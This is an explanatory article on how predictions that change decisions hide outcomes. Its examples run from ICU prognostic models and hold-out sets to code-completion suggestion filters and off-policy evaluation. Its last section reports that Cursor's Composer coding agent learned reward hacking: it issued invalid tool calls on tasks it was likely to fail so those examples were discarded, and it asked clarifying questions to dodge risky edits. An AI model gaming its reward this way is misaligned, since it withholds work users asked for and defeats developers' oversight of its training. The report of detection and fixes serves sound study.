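A prediction of death can also make death more likely if it leads doctors to give less treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't receive ECMO and dies. After being retrained on such deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients.

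A hospital can eventually discover the error in a self-defeating prediction, because the complications return when the warnings stop. The error in a self-fulfilling prediction stays hidden because the hospital never sees how the patients it excludes would do with ECMO. The treatment could improve greatly without any change in their recorded survival. A lender has the same problem with applicants it refuses, but the hospital's is worse because its records contain deaths that seem to confirm its decision, while the lender has no outcomes for those applicants.

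### Harmful models that still look accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. In the paper's main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some patients the side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because their prognosis is good. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefit.

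Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours:

| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, and the AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. More generally, when a hospital stops giving everyone a treatment that helps both groups and reserves it for those with a better prognosis, the other group always does worse and the AUC never falls.

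Van Amsterdam and colleagues also work out what a change in AUC means when the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment then changes, so the change in AUC shows whether that group is doing better or worse.

| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
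|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row covers a typical new warning system. If its warnings work, high-risk patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, so the AUC falls. A hospital that looks only at the AUC might then switch the system off even though it is saving lives.

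Checking a model's *calibration* doesn't solve the problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% risk go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has had no effect on outcomes. Either it didn't change anyone's treatment, or it changed treatment only where that made no difference. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived, so poor calibration would at least show that something had changed. But calibration also worsens when warnings succeed or when the mix of patients changes.

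In simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC without unusually strong treatment effects. Real models use many features, and real hospitals seldom treat everyone alike, so the table is a rough guide at best. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for looking back at models that hospitals introduced without a proper trial. They consider the best test to be a *cluster-randomised trial*, which gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then compares their patients' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues agree but note that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

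### When ending life support removes the outcome

Many patients who survive a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and their doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they end it, the patient dies and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. Labelling all these deaths as failures to recover would train a model largely to predict when doctors and families end life support.

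In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients at one American hospital. They treated the outcome as known for 1,068 patients, of whom 726 recovered consciousness and left hospital and 342 did not recover. For the other 1,429, nobody could know whether the brain would have recovered. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support, and 562 had another cardiac arrest or multiple organ failure.

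For an earlier study, three to five experts reviewed a summary of each uncertain case. They estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if life support had continued, choosing from seven ranges that ran from "no chance" to "more likely than not". Most estimates were 1% or lower. Shen and colleagues converted each range to a number, usually its upper end, and averaged the experts' answers for each patient.

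They then trained models with and without these estimates. For the known cases, they measured accuracy by AUC and by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. For the uncertain cases, they measured the average gap between the model's prediction and the experts' estimate.

| Model | AUC, known cases | Brier score, known cases | Gap from experts, uncertain cases |
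|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 41 points |
| Decision trees with expert estimates | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 points |
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Neural network, moderate use of expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Neural network, strong use of expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The models have similar AUCs because AUC depends only on how they rank patients, but their predicted probabilities differ greatly and could influence a decision to end life support. Models trained only on known outcomes gave the uncertain cases a much higher chance of recovery than the experts did, which is unsurprising because 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered.

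The neural networks that used the experts' estimates lost a lot of accuracy. Predicting a 68% chance of recovery for every known case would give a Brier score of 0.22. The network that made moderate use of the estimates scored slightly worse than that, and the one that made strong use of them scored much worse. Part of this loss came from the extra weight both networks gave to patients known to have recovered poorly. The decision trees came much closer to the experts' estimates and lost less accuracy.

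A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better prediction, because the experts may be wrong. They may have worked in hospitals that usually end life support for similar patients, and so have seen few of those patients get the chance to recover. A model that copies their estimates could then continue a self-fulfilling prophecy. Shen and colleagues don't claim that the estimates are true probabilities, and caution that other hospitals may have different practices. The estimates can still expose a disagreement that a test on known outcomes would miss.

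### Monitoring a model in use

American and European regulators encourage hospitals to monitor their models but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance, according to Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. One simple approach is to monitor only patients who received standard care, because no extra treatment altered their outcomes. But doctors give extra treatment mostly to high-risk patients, so the patients left to monitor are mostly low-risk, and the model's overall accuracy among them can be misleading.

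In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) instead compare untreated patients with the same score. Their method adds up the differences between expected and actual outcomes over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. It works under either of two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the outcomes treated patients would have had without treatment are missing at random, given patients' scores and other recorded details. Under the second assumption, doctors can use unrecorded information, provided the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain score would have a complication without treatment. Doctors treat those who look sickest, and 22% of the others have a complication, a gap of 8 points. If the rate among untreated patients later rises to 32% and the gap is still 8 points, the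 untreated risk for all patients with that score has risen to 40%.

The method can fail if doctors change how they choose which patients to treat. If they get better at spotting the sickest just as the overall risk rises to 40%, the gap might widen to 18 points. The rate among untreated patients would then stay at 22%, so the hospital would notice nothing. In a simulation of this kind of problem, the chance of detecting a change fell by 30% when both changes happened at once.

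Too much trust in a model also makes its errors harder to detect. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a score above 50% and almost no one below it. When the risk changed mainly among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later because so few of them went untreated. Feng and colleagues also warn that hospitals must use separate data for monitoring and retraining, because the statistical guarantees no longer hold if the same outcomes are used for both.

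### Leaving some patients without a score

A hold-out avoids these assumptions. The hospital chooses a random group of patients whose scores doctors don't see, and retrains the model only on that group. Doctors can still give these patients any treatment, but must decide without the model's help.

In the earlier example, suppose the hospital holds out 50 of the 1,000 patients and gives none of them the extra treatment. About 20 of them will have the complication, 10 more than if they had been treated, but the hospital can then estimate the untreated risk. The estimate would fall below the 25% threshold only if 12 or fewer of the 50 had the complication, and the chance of that is about 1%. Without the hold-out, retraining led to 200 extra complications in the next group.

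Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a formula for choosing the size of a hold-out. If *n* of *N* patients are in the hold-out, the total expected harm is

*k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*).

Here *k*₁ is the average harm per patient without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average harm per patient when doctors use a model trained on *n* held-out patients. A larger hold-out leaves more patients without a score but produces a better model for everyone else.

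They applied this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies between updates, they estimated that the best hold-out would contain 10,271 women, or 2.6%, and that 8,172 women would develop the condition. A second method gave a hold-out of 13,313 women and 8,164 cases, so the exact size makes little difference near the optimum. They advise erring towards a larger hold-out, because a poor model affects everyone outside the hold-out. These figures rest partly on synthetic data because the researchers didn't have the original records.

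A hospital can also use randomisation to find out whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the results. If the two groups have outcome rates *a* and *b*, the minimum number of people per group is

3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²].

For rates of 40% and 20%, this gives 41 patients per group. A test of that size would detect the difference only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detection requires about twice as many patients. If the rates are 40% and 38%, the minimum rises to about 4,570 per group. The method also assumes that predictions affect everyone similarly. If they help some patients and harm others, the average may not change.

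Both kinds of experiment may put patients at risk. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares two models. SPARRA, used in Scotland, predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year. General practitioners also consider much else they know about a patient, so going without a score is unlikely to cause serious or immediate harm, and a hold-out may be acceptable. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs that they are developing sepsis. Patients could die if its warnings were withheld, and Chislett and colleagues call a hold-out here a "gross violation" of research ethics, even if patients consent.

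A hold-out is also harder to justify than a clinical trial. Doctors running a trial are supposed to be uncertain which treatment is better, whereas a hospital keeps updating a model because it believes the model helps. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients, so a model updated on their data might work less well for everyone else. Hospitals could instead withhold scores from whole clinics chosen at random. Patients in the same clinic would then receive the same care, though care would still differ between clinics.

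Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that avoiding a hold-out can also be unethical, because if the model becomes less accurate, the harm falls on all patients instead of a small group. This argument is strongest for models like SPARRA. When a warning matters more, an inaccurate model does more harm, but withholding the warning is also more dangerous.

### Silent running and treatment records

Before launching a model, a hospital can run it *silently*, scoring real patients without showing doctors the results. Everyone is then effectively in a hold-out, and nobody loses a warning they would otherwise have received. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions without influencing anyone's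 care.

Silent trials can reveal practical problems that tests on old records miss. *DEPLOYR* reports silent trials of 12 models that predicted laboratory results. Their AUC was generally several percentage points lower than on historical data, possibly because some information in the historical records wasn't available when the models had to make live predictions.

But a silent trial can't show how much good the warnings would do. Schuler and colleagues point out that the number of bad outcomes a model correctly predicts is only an upper limit on the number its warnings could prevent. If it correctly predicts 100 and treatment prevents half of them, the warnings prevent 50. Another model might also correctly predict 100, but for patients too ill for treatment to help. Models that update their predictions every hour are even harder to assess, because a real first warning could have changed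 what happened to the patient afterwards.

After launch, hospitals can record treatments and train a model to predict each patient's outcome with and without them. Balcarcel and colleagues call this *prediction under intervention*. It works well if the records contain everything that affects both the doctor's decision and the outcome. Otherwise, the predictions can be badly wrong. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, and doctors treat 800 of them but not the 200 who look healthier in person. Treatment halves the risk for the 800 from 45% to 22.5%, while the untreated 200 have a 20% risk. A model trained on these records would predict a slightly higher risk with treatment than without it.

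Recording treatments is also difficult. Chislett and colleagues say that most British healthcare settings lack the necessary digital systems. Even when records show that a surgeon operated, they may not show how much a risk score influenced the decision.

But even incomplete records can help explain a fall in accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often doctors follow a model's recommendations. If doctors usually follow them, the model may look less accurate because the treatment is working. If doctors mostly ignore them, the hospital should look for another cause.

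## Code completion that decides when to stay silent

A code editor can show an extra suggestion and distract the programmer only for a moment, whereas a hospital can't casually withhold a sepsis warning to see what happens. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If its confidence in the prediction is high enough, it shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day and explained how the company trained it to make fewer unwanted suggestions. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and, as DevOps.com reported in December 2026, renamed it Grok Build.

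When Tab shows nothing, Cursor doesn't learn whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. This is withholding, like refusing a loan, but it happens many times a minute.

### The 25% rule

Cursor wanted to raise the accept rate, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. To illustrate the method, Jackson and colleagues give the model a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept with probability *p*, the average reward for making a suggestion is

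0.75*p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A model that maximises its reward will therefore make a suggestion when it estimates that *p* is above 25% and stay silent otherwise. With this threshold, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. To set a different threshold *t*, a developer can use a reward of 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion and −*t* for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

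*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for the best threshold. If suggestions appear instantly, the threshold is the time needed to check a suggestion divided by the time saved by accepting it. For example, if checking takes 3 seconds, writing the code by hand takes 20, and editing an accepted suggestion takes 8, the threshold is 3 / (20 − 8), or 25%.

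Cursor trains Tab with a *policy gradient* method. The model's behaviour is partly random, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Silence always earns zero reward, so it is a safe alternative to a doubtful suggestion. A similar safe option later caused problems with Cursor's coding agent. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher.

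### What the accept rate leaves out

Suppose the previous model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 250. In the same situations, the new model would make 790 suggestions and programmers would accept 32% of them, or about 253. They would accept about as many as before and reject 537 instead of 750. Despite this apparent improvement, the new model may be making better suggestions in some places and mistakenly staying silent in others.

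The accept rate can also rise while the number of accepted suggestions falls. In November 2025, GitHub published results for three updates to the "next edit suggestions" in its coding assistant Copilot. The last column below combines the first two figures for each update, treating the accept rate as the share of shown suggestions that users accepted.

| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Accepted suggestions per opportunity |
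|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The November release may still be better for programmers, who also hid suggestions 25.6% less often. But it is the only one of the three releases that reduced the number of accepted suggestions, and someone who saw only the accept rate would rank it best.

GitHub got these figures from A/B tests, which send some requests to the new model and others to the existing one. The existing model still makes suggestions at some moments when the new one would be silent, so the comparison shows part of what developers lose when the new model is silent. The tests collect no reactions at moments when both models would be silent.

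Mozannar and colleagues' data show how much can be lost when a filter hides suggestions. They collected two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft, covering 168,807 suggestions. They then trained a filter to predict which suggestions programmers would reject and checked which of the displayed ones it would have hidden. At its most aggressive reported setting, the filter would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, 91.3% of which programmers had rejected.

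Programmers had accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions in the test data. The filter would have hidden 52.9, including 4.6 that programmers accepted. They accepted 17.9 of the remaining 47.1, so the filter would have raised the acceptance rate to 38% but hidden a fifth of the accepted suggestions. The paper gives an acceptance rate of 45.6% because its formula subtracts 4.6% of the accepted suggestions instead of 4.6 out of 22.5. Mozannar and colleagues did expect their figure to be too high. A more cautious setting would have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, 94.7% of which programmers had rejected, and would have lost only about 6% of the accepted ones.

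A high accept rate can also mean that suggestions are short. In another experiment, Mozannar and colleagues used a model that predicts acceptance to choose how much of a correct solution to suggest for each of 164 programming problems. When the prompt already contained part of the solution, the top-scoring suggestion was in the shortest fifth of possible suggestions for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token, such as a word or symbol. People are more likely to accept one correct line than a whole function, but one line helps them less. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how GitHub now trains against this problem, using a second language model that judges whether a suggestion provides a complete, usable unit of code.

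### Copilot's filter and its guarantee

An earlier version of Copilot used a separate model to decide when to stay silent. Parth Thakkar's *copilot internals* examined the code of its editor extension in 2022 and found a simple statistical model with 11 inputs, including the programming language, the last character before the cursor and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the model's score was below 15%, the extension didn't request a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues think the score estimated the chance of acceptance, though they don't know how GitHub trained the model.

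GitHub (2023) confirmed that a small model in the extension used such information, and reported that it had reduced unwanted suggestions by 4.5%. One of the inputs, the programmer's most recent reaction, could prolong a silence. The programmer can't accept anything while Copilot shows nothing, so the last reaction on record may remain a rejection. The silence may still end, because the code around the cursor keeps changing. Programmers could also open a separate panel of suggestions, which apparently had no such filter.

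Mozannar and colleagues' filter comes with a guarantee that programmers would have rejected at least a chosen share of the suggestions it hides. A developer picks that share, such as 95%, and the method sets its thresholds accordingly. On the test data, the actual share was within 0.3 percentage points of the target. But those data contained only suggestions that Copilot had shown, so the guarantee doesn't extend to moments when Copilot showed nothing. It also applies only to the same version of Copilot, used by similar programmers writing in Python.

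Once the filter is in use, its log can't show whether the guarantee still holds. Suppose programmers would have accepted 5% of the hidden suggestions, and a better language model raises that to 30%. The filter still hides these suggestions, so nobody can accept them and the change doesn't appear in the log.

A test of a smaller tool shows how badly a filter can perform in situations missing from its training data. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, studied a tool that had made automatic suggestions only after certain characters, such as a full stop or an opening bracket. They trained a filter like Copilot's on the tool's logs. On past data, the filter kept 66% of the automatic suggestions that programmers had accepted and removed 65% of those they had rejected, which should have raised the accept rate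 from 2.6% to 4.9%.

The researchers then let the tool make automatic suggestions at any cursor position and tested it with 34 developers for two weeks. The accept rate was 0.62% with this filter and 1.42% without one. Hiding suggestions at random would have done better, leaving the rate at about 1.42%. The best of the four filters, which also read the surrounding code, reached 1.44%. The test was small, and the tool assigned filters by coding session, so differences between developers may explain part of the gap. But poor results are unsurprising, because the logs contained no automatic suggestions from most of the places where the filters now had to decide whether to show one.

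When the tool stayed silent, programmers could request a suggestion with a keyboard shortcut, and these requests gave De Moor and colleagues some evidence about those moments. Programmers rejected about half of the suggestions they requested, so a rejection often means that the suggestion was poor, not that help was unwanted. The researchers therefore trained their filters to allow a suggestion wherever a programmer had requested one, whether or not the programmer accepted it.

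Other recent filters don't make this distinction. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts every ignored suggestion as a negative example. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) trains on 426 accepted suggestions and 1,892 that programmers rejected or skipped by requesting another. If a tool's suggestions are poor at first, filters like these can learn to stay silent where a later, better model would be useful.

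### Evaluating a rule from another rule's log

Before releasing a different rule, developers often want to know how it would have performed. They can estimate this with *inverse propensity weighting* if the logging policy, the rule that produced the data, was partly random.

Suppose a completion tool records 1,000 moments at which it could make a suggestion. It scores 600 of them above its threshold and makes a suggestion at each, and programmers accept 180. It scores the other 400 below the threshold but still makes a suggestion at a random 5% of them, or 20, and programmers accept 8. The developer wants to know how the tool would have done if it had always made a suggestion.

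The estimated average reward of the new rule is

*V* = (1/*n*) × Σ *rᵢ* × π(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*) / μ(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*).

Here *n* is the number of moments, *xᵢ* the situation, *aᵢ* the tool's action and *rᵢ* the reward. The logging policy took that action with probability μ, called the propensity, and the new rule would take it with probability π. Dividing by the propensity gives more weight to rarely taken actions, so each one also represents the many similar moments when the tool did something else.

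In this example, the 600 suggestions above the threshold each get a weight of 1. The 20 shown below it each had a 5% chance of being shown, so they get a weight of 1 / 0.05 = 20. The 380 silent moments get a weight of 0, because the new rule is never silent. With Cursor's illustrative rewards, the suggestions above the threshold contribute 180 × 0.75 − 420 × 0.25 = 30, and those below it contribute 20 × (8 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25) = 60. The new rule's estimated reward is 90 / 1,000 = 0.09 per moment, three times the 0.03 from staying silent below the threshold.

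This seems to condemn the filter, since programmers accepted 40% of the random suggestions and the threshold is only 25%. But with 20 suggestions, the 95% interval for the accept rate is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20),

or roughly 19% to 61%. The true rate could be below 25%, in which case the filter is right to stay silent. Even if the rate were exactly 25%, programmers would accept 8 or more of 20 about 10% of the time.

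If the observed rate stayed at 40%, 41 random suggestions would bring the bottom of the interval up to 25%. At a 5% rate, that takes 820 low-scoring moments. But the observed rate varies by chance, so a test of this size would detect a true rate of 40% only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires more:

| True accept rate below the threshold | Random suggestions needed | Low-scoring moments needed |
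|---|---|---|
| 40% | 71 | 1,420 |
| 35% | 157 | 3,140 |
| 30% | 610 | 12,200 |

Cursor could collect this many in moments, but collecting them from one programmer or for a rarely used language might take months. Pooling everyone's data is faster, though it can hide a filter's errors for a particular group if the filter is right on average.

Testing the filter does little harm if it turns out to be right. If programmers would accept only 10% of the hidden suggestions, a test that showed 71 of them would produce about 64 unwanted suggestions, spread over 1,420 moments. Each would waste a few seconds of someone's time, which raises far milder ethical questions than a loan that ends in default.

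### Combining weights with predictions

Small propensities make the estimate unstable. At 5%, each accepted suggestion stands for 20 similar moments, and at 1% it stands for 100. A few chance reactions can then change the result considerably. Alternatively, a model can predict every missing reaction, which makes the estimates more stable but biases them if the model is wrong.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two approaches. For a new rule that takes action π(*x*) in situation *x*, their *doubly robust* estimate is

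*V* = (1/*n*) × Σ [*q*(*xᵢ*) + *Iᵢ* × (*rᵢ* − *q*(*xᵢ*)) / μ(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*)].

Here *q* is the model's prediction of the new rule's reward, and *Iᵢ* is 1 if the tool took the action the new rule would take and 0 otherwise. The estimate starts with the predictions and corrects them using the observed reactions.

Suppose the 400 low-scoring moments consist of 200 at the start of a function, where programmers would accept 60% of suggestions, and 200 in the middle of a line, where they would accept 20%, so the true average is 40%. By chance, the 20 random suggestions include 15 of the first kind and 5 of the second. Programmers accept 9 of the 15 and 1 of the 5. Weighting alone gives an estimate of 10 × 20 / 400 = 50%.

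A model with both rates correct predicts 120 + 40 = 160 acceptances among the 400 moments. For the 20 suggestions, it predicts 9 + 1 = 10 acceptances, which matches the result, so the correction is zero and the doubly robust estimate is 160 / 400 = 40%. If the model wrongly predicts a 10% rate everywhere, it predicts 40 acceptances in total and 2 among the 20 suggestions. The correction is then 20 × (10 − 2) = 160, which raises the estimate to 200 / 400 = 50%. In this case, a bad model makes the estimate no worse than weighting alone.

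The method is called doubly robust because either correct predictions or correct propensities are enough to remove the bias. If both are wrong, their errors multiply. Suppose the true accept rate is 40%, the model predicts 30%, and a slow connection prevents a random fifth of the test suggestions from appearing. The logged propensity is 5%, but the real one is 4%, an error of 20%. Predictions alone are off by 10 points and weighting alone by 0.4 × 20% = 8 points, but the doubly robust estimate is off by 10 × 20% = 2 points.

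Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine public datasets. They knew every possible outcome for each case but gave the methods only one, chosen at random. Estimates from predictions alone were much more biased than those from the other two methods, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than those from weighting alone.

### When the tool is always silent below the threshold

Now suppose the tool makes none of the 20 random suggestions. The log then contains no suggestions below the threshold, so the weighted estimate for the rule that always makes a suggestion is 30 / 1,000 = 0.03, the same as the filter's reward. The formula in effect counts every missing reaction as zero.

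*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) shows that the resulting bias depends on the expected reward of the actions that the logging policy never took. If programmers would accept 40% of the hidden suggestions, the true reward of the new rule is 0.09, and the estimate is too low by 0.06. If they would accept only 10%, the true reward is −0.03, and the estimate is too high by 0.06. Collecting more data under the logging policy would not reduce either error.

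The doubly robust estimator can't solve this problem either. With no reactions to correct the predictions, it simply repeats them for every silent moment.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) describes three ways to handle a lack of overlap. A developer can exclude the actions that the old rule never took, consider only new rules that stay close to the old one, or predict the missing rewards. With the first option, a completion tool stays silent wherever the old rule always did. The second allows only small changes. The third depends on how accurate the predictions are, as reject inference does in lending.

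GitHub's training uses a version of the third option. A large language model grades suggestions against written criteria, so GitHub can evaluate suggestions that no programmer has seen. The grader described in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* also compares each suggestion with a reference edit. Using these grades is probably better than assuming that every hidden suggestion is unwanted. But grading an edit as correct and complete doesn't show that the programmer wanted to be interrupted at that moment.

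How programmers react to a suggestion depends a lot on what they are doing at the time. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labelled what they had been doing or thinking at each suggestion. A model that used these labels predicted their reactions with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 61.9% without them. A grader that is given only the code lacks this information.

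Random behaviour by users can sometimes replace random behaviour by the system. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses the natural variation in what people click to evaluate new rankings, even when the old system always ranked items the same way. This works because people could see and click on the items, whereas a programmer can't react to a suggestion that never appeared. Programmers can request suggestions manually, but those requests come mostly from people who already expect the tool to help.

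### Fresh data from the current model

Cursor avoids the mismatch between old and new rules by training on *on-policy* data, which are reactions to the model it is currently improving. Basic policy gradient methods require such data because they calculate each update from the current model's actions. After an update, those actions come from an outdated model, so Cursor releases the new version and collects new reactions. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

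But fresh data don't show how people would react to suggestions the current model never makes. Cursor could update Tab every two hours and still learn nothing about situations where every version stays silent.

If the model makes such suggestions rarely, it can learn from them, but slowly. Take a simple model with a separate setting for each kind of moment. If it makes a suggestion with probability *q* and programmers accept with probability *p*, the average change from each moment is proportional to

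*q* × (1 − *q*) × (*p* − 0.25).

With *p* at 40%, this is 0.0375 when the model makes a suggestion half the time, but only about 0.0015 when it makes one 1% of the time. Learning is 25 times slower in the second case, and it stops entirely when *q* reaches zero. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often Tab still makes suggestions at moments it rates as unpromising, so outsiders can't tell how easily it would learn that staying silent was a mistake.

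Older, *off-policy* data can be more informative about the moments when today's model is silent. If last month's model made suggestions at half of those moments, its log contains people's reactions, and a developer can reweight them to check whether the new silence is justified. The old reactions become less relevant as the model's suggestions and people's habits change, but a developer who keeps only the latest data loses them.

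### Randomness that reaches below the cut-off

A tool can behave randomly and still have no overlap. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems in which a low-compute model scores possible actions and a high-compute model carries out only the promising ones. The paper's selection rule gives zero probability to every action that scores below a cut-off. It chooses among the rest with probability proportional to exp(β × score), so a smaller β makes that choice more random.

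Suppose three possible suggestions have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the cut-off is 0.25. The probabilities are:

| β | Score 0.5 | Score 0.3 | Score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Even at the most random setting, the system never selects the third suggestion. If that suggestion's true value is 0.6, the system will get no feedback that shows it. More randomness only improves the data about suggestions that already pass the cut-off.

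Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. The system can occasionally choose from all the actions, including those below the cut-off. If it does so 6% of the time and gives the three suggestions equal chances, the third has a 2% chance of being chosen. Alternatively, a separate audit can try rejected actions at a known rate. The developer then weights each result by the inverse of its propensity or uses the doubly robust estimator. Wang and colleagues leave open how high the minimum propensity must be when both the model and its users keep changing.

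They describe the hidden outcomes as missing not at random. But if the log includes the scores and nothing else affected the decision, the only problem is lack of overlap. A developer can fix that by changing the tool, but a lender may never recover what a loan officer noticed about an applicant.

How to distribute the random suggestions depends on what the developer wants to learn. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that equal probabilities for all actions give the best worst-case accuracy when the developer knows nothing about the rewards or the rule they will later evaluate. Equal probabilities can produce many unwanted suggestions, and any knowledge of the rewards allows a better design. For example, a tool could make suggestions at 8% of moments just below the threshold and 2% of those far below it, with weights of 12.5 and 50 respectively. Wang and colleagues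 instead recommend an audit rate that doesn't depend on the scores, because the audit is meant to check those scores.

An audit is also the only direct way to test a guarantee like the one for Mozannar and colleagues' filter. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves, for systems that select documents for review, that labels on the selected items can't establish how much the system missed, so someone has to sample the excluded items. For the filter, if the developer showed programmers 59 randomly chosen hidden suggestions and they accepted none, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that programmers would accept fewer than 5% of hidden suggestions. If the true acceptance rate were 3%, however, there would be only a 17% chance that programmers would reject all 59. The developer would then need to show about 600 to have an 80% chance of confirming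 the guarantee.

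## A coding agent that learned to avoid being graded

Cursor also makes Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Composer on live users' reactions, and how this twice taught it to behave in ways that left nothing to penalise.

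Developers mostly train coding agents on simulated tasks. But a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so Cursor added training on real sessions. In each cycle, it collected billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turned their reactions into rewards and adjusted the model. It then checked that the new version had not got worse before releasing it. Each cycle took about five hours.

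In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These figures are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the repairs described below contributed. If the first figure counts only edits that Composer made, it could also have improved because Composer avoided risky edits. But avoiding work would probably annoy users, so the fall in dissatisfied messages is some evidence against that explanation.

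### Two ways to escape a score

Composer has to issue a correctly formatted tool call to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

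The second problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and Cursor couldn't penalise code that Composer hadn't written. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function. As a result, the editing rate fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. The post doesn't describe the new reward.

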